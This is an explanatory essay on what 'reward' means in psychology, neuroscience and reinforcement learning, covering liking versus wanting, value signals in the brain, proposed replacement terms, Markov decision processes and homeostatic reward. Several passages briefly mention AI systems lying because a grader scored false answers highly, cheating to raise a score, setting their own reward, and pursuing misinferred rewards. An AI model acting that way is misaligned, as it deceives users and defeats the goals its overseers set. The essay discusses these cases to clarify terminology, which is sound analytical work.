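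Berridge and Kringelbach answer differently, because they do not infer liking from choice. How a rat moves its tongue when sugar touches it is evidence about liking, and how hard it works to get sugar is evidence about wanting. Tongue movements are behaviour too, but they are not the behaviour being explained, so the explanation is not circular. They don't show that the rat feels anything, and Berridge and Kringelbach put "liking" in quotation marks partly to avoid claiming that they do. They suggest judging the study of pleasure by whether it produces important new conclusions about the brain, as people judge the study of memory or perception.

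White's definition is the most open to challenge. He thinks that the only way to infer a pleasant state in an animal that can't speak is to show that it has learned which action leads to which outcome. But a rat could know that running leads to food, and run for it, without feeling anything, if something in its brain made food worth seeking. People can report their feelings, but Berridge and Kringelbach note that these reports are imperfect evidence, since someone who has given birth may rate a pain differently from someone whose worst pain was a stubbed toe.

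A behaviourist could also accept subjective value as a summary of choices and deny only that it causes them. Many economists take roughly this position. Hayden and Niv cite Milton Friedman's comparison with a billiards player, who makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry, although he hasn't. Neuroscientists who study economic choice have usually assumed instead that the brain does compute and compare values.

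### Choosing without computing values

Hayden and Niv argue that the brain does not normally work this way. By "value" they mean a single number for the worth of an item, on a scale (a "common currency") that applies to apples, effort and waiting time alike. They accept that the brain can produce such numbers when it has to, but doubt that it usually needs them. Someone choosing between an orange and a car takes the orange if thirsty and the car if they have somewhere to go, without working out what either is worth.

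People can also choose by simple rules. Suppose someone looking for a flat takes the cheaper of any two, unless the rents are within £50 of each other, in which case she takes the larger. She sees three:

- flat X, at £1,000 a month, with 40 square metres;
- flat Y, at £1,040, with 50 square metres;
- flat Z, at £1,080, with 60 square metres.

She prefers Y to X and Z to Y, because in both cases the rents are close and she goes by size. But she prefers X to Z, because X is £80 cheaper. Giving each flat a single value can't produce these choices, since Z would have to be worth more than Y, Y more than X, and X more than Z. Hayden and Niv note that people sometimes have stable circular preferences like these. They also doubt Bernoulli's solution to the coin game. A curve that explains why people refuse to pay $10 has to flatten so quickly that it doesn't fit their other choices, and rules of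 thumb fit the coin game better.

Their main alternative comes from reinforcement learning. Some programs learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, without estimating what each action is worth. In one design, the actor-critic model, the "critic" estimates how much reward to expect from a situation as a whole. The "actor" holds a tendency to take each action, and raises or lowers it according to the prediction error.

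Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that produce one, two, three and three drops of juice. Suppose the learner starts by choosing all four equally often. The critic will come to expect the average, 2.25 drops. The prediction errors for the four actions are then

1 − 2.25 = −1.25, 2 − 2.25 = −0.25, 3 − 2.25 = 0.75, 3 − 2.25 = 0.75

so the actor becomes less inclined to take the first two actions and more inclined to take the others. As it earns more, the critic's expectation rises towards 3, and the error for the two-drop action falls towards −1. In the end the actor may always take the third action, with final tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This is an optimal policy. But nobody could tell from those four numbers that the fourth action pays just as well as the third, or that the second pays more than the first.

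Some human errors look like the result of this kind of learning. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. Later they had to choose between the worse option of the winning pair and the better option of the losing pair. They tended to choose the one from the losing pair, although it could only lose. This makes sense if they had learned "choose this one" and "avoid that one" instead of what each option was worth.

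A defender of value could say that the subjects had learned values relative to each pair. The worse winner was below average for its pair and the better loser was above average, so a learner that stored those differences would make the same mistake. Hayden and Niv accept that models which rescale values to the situation can explain some other effects of context. I think this defense succeeds only partly at most, because a value that holds only within one pair is of little use as a common currency for comparing options.

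The actor-critic model itself has a more serious difficulty. If one action brings juice, another brings food and a third takes a lot of effort, the learner must measure juice, food and effort on one scale to compute its prediction errors. Hayden and Niv admit that reinforcement learning assumes a common currency for rewards in this sense, though they say it need not have the consistency that economists expect. Their alternative therefore still needs values for learning, even though it doesn't use them at the moment of choice.

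The policy account also has trouble with sudden changes. If a monkey drinks its fill of juice A and immediately begins to favour B, a fixed set of tendencies can't explain the switch. The monkey might have learned separate tendencies for different levels of thirst, or its brain might work out afresh what the juices are worth. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can work out values afresh when necessary, so the disagreement is mostly about how often it does.

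### Looking for value in the brain

Schultz grants that value is a theoretical quantity, but argues that finding neurons that signal it confirms the concept. However, it is hard to know what a neuron is signalling. Suppose a cell fires faster when a monkey sees the cue for juice A than when it sees the cue for juice B, and the monkey prefers A. O'Doherty (2014), in *The problem with value*, lists several things other than value that such a response could represent. The cell might register which juice is coming or how informative the cue is. It might reflect the monkey's body getting ready, with a faster heartbeat or the start of a lick. Or the monkey may be paying more attention to A.

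Attention makes value hard to measure in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes where many researchers have reported value signals. In *Covert shift of attention modulates the value encoding in the orbitofrontal cortex*, a visual disturbance changed how neurons there responded to reward cues, probably by drawing the monkeys' attention automatically. The effect hardly weakened over three months of recording in one monkey and five in the other. *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation* (2022) attributes more of the response to how strongly an item stands out because of its reward than to where the animal is attending. If this is right, the main confounding factor is salience, which is more closely tied to value than spatial attention is and therefore harder to separate from it.

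Experimenters can exclude these alternatives one at a time. A puff of air in the face grabs a monkey's attention, but the monkey does not want it, so a cell that responds in the same way to the puff and the juice is probably not signalling value. If the monkey drinks A until it prefers B, a cell that registers only the taste of A should respond as before, while a value cell should respond less. But the monkey may also pay less attention to A and lick more slowly, so a single test is not enough. Schultz recommends designing experiments in which value varies independently of sensory features and attention. O'Doherty thinks researchers can also learn about decision-making from the other signals, and he does not conclude that the brain lacks value signals.

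Hayden and Niv are more sceptical. They note that in an early study by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. The neurons might have been rescaling their responses because they can fire only so fast, and some later studies did find steadier responses. Hayden and Niv favour the explanation that the cells were signalling which option the monkey preferred. They also think it may be impossible, even in principle, to tell a value cell from a preference cell, because an experimenter would need a case in which value and preference differ but has no measure of value apart from preference.

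That last argument seems too strong, because Hayden and Niv describe evidence that would count against them. If the brain puts values on a common scale, its response to two 0.1 ml offers of juice together, in a combination new to the monkey, should match its response to a single 0.2 ml offer. The response should also stay the same when mere exposure to an option makes the monkey choose it more often, since exposure does not make the juice worth more. On exposure and similar manipulations, the evidence they cite favours them, because activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes when such methods shift preferences. As of 2021 they knew of nobody who had tested the prediction about combined offers.

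## The proposal to name events and valuations with different words

One proposal would replace the word "reward" with separate terms for events and valuations. Its supporters would use "hedonic stimulus" or "contingent stimulus" for what happens to the agent, and "subjective value" or "valence" for how the agent values it. The proposal starts from the fact that an experimenter can describe juice without mentioning its worth, whether or not the brain ever reduces that worth to a single number. Similarly, a pellet in a rat's tray would be a stimulus, and how much the rat cares about it would be its subjective value to that rat.

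The proposal has no recognised author, and psychologists were already using all of its terms. *The Expression and Transfer of Valence Associated with Social Conformity* uses similar wording, describing "hedonic stimuli" that transfer valence to neutral stimuli paired with them. Casino chips, for example, keep people gambling because they are associated with money, which gets its valence from what it can buy. Learning what a chip is worth changes its valence without changing the chip itself, which is awkward to explain if "reward" means both the chip and its valence.

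### Five sentences in the new words

"The rat got a reward" may mean only that a pellet arrived. It may also mean that the rat earned the pellet, that the pellet made it press the lever more, or that it enjoyed eating. A reader will probably conclude that the rat liked the pellet and will press again, though the experimenter may have observed neither. Behaviour analysts also sometimes call something a reward when they presume that it is a reinforcer but have not shown that it changes behaviour, according to Aubrey Daniels' *Reinforcers, Rewards, and Incentives*.

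Whether that conclusion is right depends on the state of the rat. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) revives Hull's idea of drive, which it treats as a measure of how far the body is from its ideal internal state, and defines reward as a fall in drive:

reward = drive before eating − drive after eating

Suppose drive is the distance from the ideal. If a rat is 10 units short of energy and a pellet supplies 4, its drive falls from 10 to 6 and the reward is 4. If a second rat is 1 unit short, the same pellet takes it 3 units past the ideal, so its drive rises from 1 to 3 and the reward is −2. In the new vocabulary, both rats received the same contingent stimulus, but it had positive subjective value only for the first.

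"Dopamine neurons fire more when things turn out better than the animal expected" is more accurate than "dopamine encodes reward". The shorter sentence could mean that the neurons register the arrival of juice, its worth to the monkey, or the monkey's pleasure in drinking it. None of these fits the recordings by Schultz and colleagues very well, because the neurons stopped responding to juice that the monkey fully expected. The two new vocabularies have no term for the difference between outcome and expectation, so a writer would still need "prediction error".

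The old sentence also tempts people to draw conclusions about happiness from findings about dopamine. In *Why Behaviorism, to Survive and Triumph, Must Abandon Its Very Name* (2001), A. J. Marr points out that behaviourists treat a reinforcer as a discrete event, while neuroscientists place reinforcement in the prediction error. Marr concludes that if reinforcers amount to positive prediction errors, happiness is simply a matter of finding ways to have more of them. This may be partly true. *Subjective functions* (2025) cites a gambling experiment in which people's recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy they said they were. But the conclusion needs support from experiments like that one, not just recordings of dopamine neurons.

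Researchers now use the same words for language models. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "value neurons" for units that predict how well the model's current reasoning will turn out, and "dopamine neurons" for units that predict errors in such estimates. It restricts the analogy to the computations these units perform. A reader who thinks of dopamine as the pleasure chemical could easily miss that restriction.

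"Money is rewarding to her" is less misleading, because "to her" shows that the sentence is about a person's valuation. But it doesn't specify whether she enjoys getting money, wants it, or repeats whatever brings it. *Sensitivity to intrinsic rewards is domain general and related to mental health* reports experiments with 132, 171 and 180 people that measured the three separately. On average, participants liked receiving money, wanted it, and chose the cue that led to it more often than chance, so the three tend to go together, at least for money. But a particular woman might work overtime for a bonus and feel nothing when it comes, or want it only because the rent is due. "Money has high subjective value for her" describes what she would give up to get it, and "getting money pleases her" describes how she feels.

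People who say "the model was rewarded for lying" often mean that a scoring rule gave high scores to false answers during training. This can happen unintentionally, for example when a grader who can't check an answer prefers the more confident one, which is sometimes false. The sentence could also mean that the model lied more often as a result, or that it valued the score and lied to get it. Only the last meaning includes a motive, and listeners tend to assume it because people who do something for a reward usually want the reward. It is clearer to say "The scoring rule gave high scores to false answers". "Contingent stimulus" would be an odd name for the score, because a learning rule can use the score to change the model without the model perceiving it.

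"The agent maximises reward" has a similar problem. It might mean that training changes a program in ways that tend to raise its score, that the finished program earns as high a score as possible, or that the program aims at the score. Most people would take it the last way, as they would "the firm maximises profit", and would expect the agent to cheat if cheating raised the score. If "reward" means whatever the agent values, the sentence is nearly empty. A careful writer could say "Training adjusted the program to raise its score", and then give any evidence about what the program pursues.

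The sentence also doesn't distinguish what is good in itself from what is good for what it leads to. Suppose someone chooses a train ticket over a sweet that is worth 1 to her. The ticket gives her nothing by itself but leads to a holiday worth 10. If a program infers her rewards from such choices on the assumption that she considers only what each option contains, it will conclude that tickets are worth 9 more than sweets as ends in themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, the reward function a common learning method infers from people's choices differs only by a constant from their value function, which counts everything a situation leads to. An AI system that pursued the inferred rewards would collect tickets whether or not they led to a holiday. The term "subjective value" doesn't prevent this confusion any better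 than "reward" does, because the ticket does have subjective value for her.

### How well the new words work

"Hedonic" describes an event's pleasantness, and "contingent" describes its dependence on the agent's behaviour. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, describe an experiment in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc after each correct response. At first the disc did not improve their performance, so it seems to have been a contingent stimulus that they did not care about. After they had watched other children receive discs, it did improve their performance. "Contingent stimulus" works well here because it applies to the disc throughout and leaves open whether the children value it. A man who hears a favourite song through an open window receives a hedonic stimulus, although he did nothing to bring it about. A writer who offers the two terms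 as alternatives therefore has to say which property is at issue.

"Hedonic" has an advantage over "reward" because it covers unpleasant events, such as shocks, as well as pleasant ones. But it classifies an event by its usual effect on feelings, so part of the old ambiguity returns. That effect can wear off. *Subjective functions* notes that people find a food they liked at first less pleasant after eating it repeatedly, and that lottery winners take less pleasure than others in everyday events. The effect also varies between people. Most find bacon appetising, but a vegetarian may find it repulsive. If a psychologist writes that a vegetarian received a hedonic stimulus, the reader cannot tell whether the vegetarian enjoyed it.

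A defender could reply that "hedonic stimulus" refers to what is normal for the species, so sugar would count as one even for someone who feels sick. This is workable, but it makes the term less purely about outside events than the proposal requires. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* points out that the environment does not evaluate anything, not even food. Evolution has presumably given animals internal mechanisms that do. It is often simpler to name the event, such as "a pellet" or "a score of 1".

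The term "subjective value" is ambiguous when expectation and experience differ. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, the philosopher Jeremy Pober (2024) imagines Marge, who has never eaten frogs' legs and is sure she will hate them. She tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. Her expectation suggests that their subjective value to her was negative just before the first bite, but the experience she was about to have suggests that it was positive.

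Pober thinks the difference between expected and received reward has moral consequences. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder identify a person's desires with what the brain treats as a reward when it arrives. On their reading of the neuroscience, the brain in chronic addiction mainly overpredicts how much reward the drug will bring. They infer that addicts' behaviour does not come from their own desires, and that they are therefore less responsible for it. Pober thinks desires should be identified with the brain's prediction of reward instead, and if so the argument fails. A single term for expected and received reward would hide this disagreement, so "subjective value" usually needs "expected" or "experienced" in front of it.

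### What valence is

"Valence" is less common outside psychology than "reward", but it is just as ambiguous, because psychologists apply it to objects and events as well as to feelings. The word entered English-language psychology in 1935 through translations of the German psychologist Kurt Lewin. *Toward a common theory for learning from reward, affect, and motivation* distinguishes three valences: outcomes range from appetitive to aversive, feelings from pleasant to unpleasant, and motivation from approach to avoidance. For someone who has eaten far too much, another plate of food may still be an appetitive outcome, though they don't want it and wouldn't enjoy it. Whether the food has "positive valence" therefore depends on which of the three is meant.

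The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, uses "valence" only for an aspect of mental states, the part that makes a pain unpleasant or a drink pleasant to someone thirsty. He compares two theories of it. Imperativism, which Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward defend, holds that valence is a command about an experience, either "more of this!" or "less of this!" Evaluativism, which Carruthers prefers, holds that valence represents how good or bad something is for the creature's survival and reproduction. On this view, the representation is rough and needs no concept of goodness, much as one can see that one crowd is bigger than another without counting.

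Carruthers argues that valence must at least represent value. It carries information about what is good or bad for the animal, and would otherwise be of little use in choosing or learning. Once imperativists accept this, their claim that valence is a command seems unnecessary. For example, when an apple tastes better than expected, the brain can raise its stored value for apples without any instruction to have more of the experience.

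Carruthers also argues from brain anatomy. If positive valence were a command to act, one would expect to find it near the regions that plan action, but neuroscientists mostly find it in circuits that link the orbitofrontal cortex with the ventral striatum, deep in the brain. This evidence is suggestive, but its strength depends on how similar a command as vague as "more of this!" should be to a plan for moving an arm.

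Carruthers also points to people who can't stop looking at a gruesome accident. If their horror were the command "less of this!", they should look away. Evaluativists can say that people keep looking because very bad things are important to know about and so attract attention. An imperativist could answer that the horror does command them to stop, but a separate mechanism holds their attention.

Barlassina and Hayward object that some moods feel bad without being about anything, so they can't represent anything as bad. Carruthers replies that a depressed person looks at a blue sky or a bank of flowers and thinks "Meh!", which suggests that the mood evaluates the world in general. That seems right, but failing to find a blue sky good is different from finding it bad, as Carruthers concedes.

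The dispute affects whether "subjective value" and "valence" can be used interchangeably. If Carruthers is right, the two are closely related, though valence can misrepresent value. For example, someone who gets sick after eating chicken salad may find chicken disgusting for weeks, and if a virus caused the sickness, the disgust misrepresents the chicken's value. If imperativism is right, valence is an instruction about an experience and doesn't represent what the chicken is worth. Carruthers adds that if valence underlies all decisions, imperativism implies that people only ever choose in order to have certain experiences. Most people who write "valence" in place of "reward" probably don't mean to take a position on that.

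Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses "valence" in yet another sense, for a brain signal that determines whether a thought persists. If the thought "I could open the window" has positive valence, it stays and may lead to action. If it has negative valence, the brain discards it and looks for another. Valence in this sense belongs to thoughts, so two thoughts about the same activity can differ in valence. "I'll go to the gym and keep my resolution" may be positive while "I'll go to the cold, smelly gym" is negative.

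Byrnes separates valence from hedonic tone, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, although many psychologists treat the two terms as synonyms. In this model, valence is a weighted average of hedonic tone and a guess the brain has learned from experience. Suppose a woman who is cold thinks of going upstairs for a sweater. If the learned guess is +6, the hedonic tone is −2, and the two count equally, the valence is (6 − 2) ÷ 2 = 2. She goes, though she doesn't enjoy the climb. Carruthers would presumably say that the effort has negative valence and the prospect of warmth has positive valence. Byrnes and Carruthers would probably disagree about whether climbing the stairs was a positively valenced experience, while agreeing about what she felt and did.

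Byrnes accepts that "people do things when the valence is positive" should sound almost tautological, so valence is a poor explanation of why someone went upstairs unless the signal can be identified separately. The testable claim is that the brain contains a signal with the properties Byrnes describes. Byrnes presents the account of hedonic tone, in particular, as tentative.

Scientists also disagree about the structure of valence. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, valence could be a single scale from bad to good, a pair of opposed systems, or the product of many interacting processes, and some data are consistent with each. On a single scale, relief from pain and pleasure in chocolate might be movements in the same direction. With two systems, someone could have strong positive and negative valence at once, and a single number for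 the total would not show that both were strong.

### Incentives and reward valuation

The psychologist Francesco Rigoli keeps the word "reward" but gives it a narrower meaning. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) supposes that a person making a choice has beliefs about what each action will lead to, and a reward function that gives each outcome a number. If the open fridge is worth 0, a chocolate bar is worth 10 and the chance of finding one is 0.9, opening the fridge has an expected value of 9. Outcomes with positive numbers are rewards, those with negative numbers are punishments, and both are incentives. Outcomes worth 0 are neutral, although they may be useful as means to other outcomes.

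In this scheme, a pellet is a reward only if the animal's reward function gives it a positive number, so whether something is a reward depends on how the animal values it. The term "reward function" can confuse people who read both psychology and computer science. In computer science it is usually the designer's rule for scoring a program, whereas Rigoli's reward function belongs to the person or animal making the choice.

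Rigoli divides incentives into innate ones, such as food and pain, and acquired ones, which people and animals learn to value. To distinguish acquired incentives from things valued only as a means, Rigoli relies on an experiment in which Parkinson and colleagues showed rats a visual cue before giving them sugar water, then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue. If they had wanted the cue only as a way to get sugar water, they should have stopped. Rigoli and Lennon apply the idea to history, suggesting that a medieval French serf whose lord punished disobedience might come to value obedience for its own sake. Obedience isn't much like a stimulus, so the two-vocabulary proposal has a word for the value the serf places on obedience but no good word for obedience itself.

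Rigoli's numbers represent what an agent expects an outcome to be worth, and this expectation can be out of date. In a 1992 study, Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then fed some of them until they were full. When pressing no longer produced food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. Rigoli explains that the full rats still gave the food a positive value because they had only ever eaten it when hungry. When pressing did produce food, the full rats soon stopped. In Rigoli's sense, the food was a reward to them until they ate it while full. The scheme doesn't cover pleasure, because Rigoli takes the reward function to concern wanting and not liking.

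The US National Institute of Mental Health's framework for studying mental illness has another term, *Reward Valuation*, which covers the processes by which people compute "the probability and benefits of a prospective outcome". This definition combines probability and benefit, which Rigoli separates. A depressed man who turns down a party invitation may think that he wouldn't enjoy the party, or that he would but his friends will probably cancel. Either would be a change in reward valuation, but a therapist would want to know which it was. The framework lists the term under "Positive Valence Systems", which groups together words that reformers want to keep apart.

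The table shows which parts of the rat's situation each scheme can name. A dash means that it has no specific term.

| Scheme | The event | Its dependence on the act | The strengthening | The signal that drives learning | Pleasure | Worth to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour analysis | Reinforcer, if it strengthens | Contingency | Reinforcement | – | – | – |
| The two-vocabulary proposal | Hedonic or contingent stimulus | Contingency | – | – | Valence, on some definitions | Subjective value |
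| Rigoli | Outcome | Transition function (the agent's beliefs about it) | – | – | – | Value |
| NIMH | Prospective outcome | – | – | – | – | Reward valuation (includes probability) |
| *Toward a common theory for learning from reward, affect, and motivation* | Appetitive or aversive outcome | – | Reinforcement | – | Affective valence | Reward valence |
| *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* | Outcome | Instrumental conditioning | – | Reinforcement or reward | Liking | Incentive value |

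The gaps in the second row are the most serious for the proposal. It has separate words for the event and its worth, but none for the strengthening or the signal that drives it. Neuroscientists and AI researchers are often talking about these, so they would have to keep "reinforcement" and "reward signal" or find replacements.

### The case for keeping "reward"

An alternative is to keep the words "reward" and "reinforcement" and define them. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* does this in its glossary. It defines both as feedback from an outcome, but reinforcement strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response, while reward strengthens the link between an action and its outcome. These definitions are precise, and they distinguish two kinds of learning, which the term "subjective value" does not. Many sciences give ordinary words special meanings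 without much harm. Physics students, for example, get used to a definition of "work" that excludes holding a heavy box still.

Behaviour analysts can also avoid some confusion through grammar. Aubrey Daniels' *Reward or Reinforce?* includes a passage from the behaviour analyst Charles Catania, who says that one reinforces responses, not organisms, though people sometimes speak of rewarding an organism. "The pellets reinforced pressing" is therefore a claim about pressing. An editor can spot the mistake in "the pellets reinforced the rat", but no similar rule would catch a misuse of "valence".

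Some theorists need one word that applies whether or not anything happens outside the agent. George Ainslie uses "reward" for an internal process that selects among a person's options, because he thinks psychologists strain to trace every human goal back to an outside event such as food. The wish to finish a crossword, for example, might be hard to trace to such an event, and "stimulus" is a poor name for whatever satisfies it. "Subjective value" would be better, but it refers to how much an option is worth, not to the process that makes people choose it.

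Careful authors define the words differently. Arpaly and Schroeder say that something is a reward if it triggers reinforcement learning, White reserves the word for a conscious pleasant state, and the glossary ties it to knowledge of what an action leads to. Someone who reads all three has to remember which definition each one uses. Authors can also slip from their own definition into another sense, as Schultz and colleagues did when they defined reward as a value and then used the word for the juice. A new word with fewer associations might make such slips rarer, or at least easier to notice.

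That is probably the best argument for changing the words, and reformers have used it to support different changes. The 1993 proposal to revise the language of conditioning would have kept "reinforcer" and changed its definition, while the AI researcher Alex Turner has suggested renaming the reward signal after the strengthening it produces. But a writer who switches to "valence" still has to define it, because the word already has several conflicting definitions. Students would also still have to learn the old meanings to read a century of papers about reward and reinforcement.

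## Where reinforcement learning places the reward signal

The proposal to speak of "hedonic stimuli" and "subjective value" leaves the signal that drives learning without a name. Reinforcement learning has an exact name for it, because programmers had to write the signal into a formula before a computer could use it. The formula is part of a description of a task called a Markov decision process, which consists of:

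- a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions available in each state;
- the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action;
- a reward function, which gives the reward to expect, as a single number, for taking an action in a state.

"Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action. The agent does well if it collects a large return, which is the next reward, plus γ times the one after that, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1.

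A standard example is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. It earns 1 for each can and −3 if its battery dies and someone has to rescue and recharge it. Suppose that a search finds two cans on average, while waiting for people to bring cans yields one. A search that starts with a high battery leaves it low half the time. A search that starts with a low battery kills it three times in ten, and then the robot gets no cans. If γ is 0.9, these are the robot's options when its battery is low:

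| Action | Expected reward now | Expected return, if the robot acts as well as possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 0 | 12.4 |
| Wait | 1 | 12.2 |
| Search | 0.5 | 12.0 |

Recharging has the highest value even though its reward is the lowest, at zero. Its value comes only from the cans that the robot can collect later. Someone who heard that the robot "finds recharging rewarding" would probably think, wrongly, that recharging itself earns a reward.

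Sutton and Barto's broader claim, the reward hypothesis, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a number that the agent receives. Haas quotes it in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers. The claim is about how goals can be expressed, and expressing one correctly takes care. Suppose a designer wants a robot to escape a maze quickly, and gives it a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting. A robot that takes an hour scores as well as one that takes a minute. A reward of −1 for every step before the escape would express the goal better.

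### Outside the agent and inside the skin

Textbook diagrams show the reward coming to the agent from its environment because reinforcement learning researchers count anything the agent can't change at will as part of the environment. If the can-collecting robot could set its own reward, it could give itself a high reward without leaving its charger, and the reward would no longer define its task.

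The boundary marks the limit of what the agent controls, but the agent may know about things beyond it. An agent may know exactly how its rewards depend on its states and actions and still find the task difficult, just as someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

By this rule, a robot's motors and sensors belong to its environment, and so do an animal's muscles, bones and sense organs. If something in a rat's brain computes its reward, the reward is inside the rat but outside the agent. Researchers can put the boundary in different places for different purposes. In a model of driving, the actions might be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, or choices of where to go. One robot can even contain two agents, where one agent's decisions are part of the situation the other faces.

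Haas points out that an external reward is unproblematic for a machine, because a researcher designs it to communicate what the machine should achieve, but animals have no such designer. Juechems and Summerfield, whom Haas quotes, call this puzzle the paradox of reward. Nobody awards an animal points as a video game does, and animals don't obviously have a channel for receiving rewards apart from their ordinary senses, which register the taste of an apple only as an observation. Evolved mechanisms may turn such observations into rewards, and people might also compute rewards from their distance to goals they have set themselves, such as getting married or going to graduate school.

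The textbook diagram gives little support for using "reward" to mean an event in the outside world. The reward in the diagram is a number, and it comes from outside only in the sense that the agent can't choose it. In an animal, a memory or a hallucination could set off the corresponding signal even when there is no food pellet.

Researchers who compare learning algorithms with brains also separate the reward signal from the reinforcement signal, the number a learning rule uses directly to scale its changes to the program. In some simple algorithms the two are the same. In temporal-difference learning, the reinforcement signal is the prediction error, which is the reward signal plus the change in predicted value. That change corresponds to what psychologists call conditioned reinforcement, in which an event strengthens behaviour because it has come to predict something like food. In these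 terms, what Schultz calls the dopamine neurons' reward signal is closer to a reinforcement signal.

In reinforcement learning, a negative reinforcement signal tends to make an action less likely, whereas Skinner's negative reinforcement makes it more likely. The term "reward signal" can also mislead, because the brain probably has no single one. Many of its systems assess how good or bad things are, and the number in the equations is best thought of as a summary of their combined effect.

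### Rewards that serve fitness

If the reward comes from inside the organism, one can ask which rewards would serve the organism best. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) divides the environment into an external part and an internal part. The internal part contains a "critic" that turns events into rewards and passes them to the learner. The paper defines the best reward function for a given learner as the one that leads to the highest average fitness across the environments the learner might be born into. Fitness here is a score for the learner's whole life, and the learner never receives it.

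One of their simulations puts a creature in a grid of 36 squares, which barriers divide into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ from life to life. The creature is not hungry for one step after it eats, and each such step adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty creature can't eat, and after a drink its thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on every step.

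Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. Creatures lived for 75,000 steps and learned by trial and error which actions led to the most reward. The best reward function was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry creature therefore lost 0.04 more on each step if it was also thirsty, although thirst did not count towards the fitness score. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst in this way. The size of the penalty mattered, because under some reward functions creatures put so much effort into avoiding thirst that they ate too rarely. The 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry probably means little, since creatures were rarely free of hunger.

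A creature that already knew how its world worked would presumably not need a penalty for thirst, since it would drink in order to eat. The penalty helps a creature that has to learn this, because it gives feedback long before the next meal. In a second simulation, closed boxes contained food only in the second half of a creature's life. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes from the start, so creatures spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, which an observer might have called curiosity or play, and were ready when the food came.

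These simulations show that a reward can be useful without measuring what it is useful for. A rat finding something rewarding is therefore weak evidence that the thing itself helps the rat survive. The simulations do not show that evolution gave real animals the best possible rewards, because Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively through a small set of reward functions, which evolution could not do.

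### Reward as relief

The critic might compute the fall in drive, which is how *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* defines reward. Drive can simply equal the body's distance from its ideal state, but the general formula, from a theory that Keramati and Gutkin developed, allows other shapes:

drive = (|deviation 1|ᵃ + |deviation 2|ᵃ + …)^(1/b)

The deviations might be in energy, water and temperature, and the modeller chooses a and b. If energy is the only need, a is 4 and b is 2, then drive is the square of the deficit. A pellet that supplies 2 units of energy has these effects:

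| Deficit before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The pellet is the same in every row, but its reward is nine times as large at a deficit of 10 as at a deficit of 2. If drive were equal to the deficit, the reward would be 2 in both cases. So even if the theory is right, an experimenter who knows that a hungry rat got a pellet can't calculate the reward without also knowing how drive depends on the deficit.

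The squared version predicts some caution about gambles. For a rat with a deficit of 10, a double pellet lowers drive from 100 to 36. That is a reward of 64, less than twice the reward of 36 from a single pellet. If the rat can choose between one pellet for certain and a coin toss for two pellets or none, it should take the certain pellet, because the toss is worth only 32 on average. Bernoulli's gambler turned down the coin game for a similar reason.

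The reward also depends on the rat's other needs, so thirst makes food less rewarding. If the rat is short of 10 units of water as well as 10 of energy, the same pellet lowers drive from √(10⁴ + 10⁴), about 141, to √(8⁴ + 10⁴), about 119, and the reward is about 23 instead of 36.

One might expect such a rat to starve itself so that it could earn more from eating. It would gain nothing by doing so. Letting its deficit grow from 8 to 10 costs it 36, and the pellet earns the 36 back only later, when it counts for less. More generally, for any route that takes the body back to its ideal state,

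total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive along the way

The rat cannot change its starting drive, so it gets the most reward by keeping its later drive as low as possible. If γ were 1, every route back would give the same total reward.

The theory has more difficulty with food that tastes good but does nothing for the body. For example, animals like the sweetener sucralose, which gives them no energy. Real food also takes a long time to digest, so the need falls long after the act that obtained the food. In *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, Peter Dayan addresses both problems by suggesting that liking is a provisional estimate of a food's long-run value. Taste provides the estimate immediately, and signals from the gut later confirm or cancel it.

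Dayan builds this into the prediction error with a function φ, which gives each state an advance estimate of its worth. Without discounting, the error becomes

δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(current)] + V(next) − V(current)

Computer scientists call this potential-based shaping. Suppose that φ is 0 before a rat tastes a sweet food, 1 from the taste until a signal arrives from the gut, and 0 afterwards. The bracketed term then adds 1 at the taste and subtracts 1 at the gut signal, whether the food is nutritious or only a sweetener. When the gut signal arrives, r is 1 if the food is nutritious and 0 if it is a sweetener. The sweet taste speeds up the rat's learning, but because the bracketed term totals 0 for either food, the rat eventually values each food only for its nutrition. Dayan compares liking to a loan that later processes have to repay.

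Dayan simulated three flavours. One that was nutritious but not sweet gained value slowly but ended with the most. One that was very sweet but had no nutrition gained value quickly and then lost it all. The third was moderately sweet and moderately nutritious, and its value soon settled at the right level. At the time of writing, Dayan knew of nobody who had run this experiment on animals.

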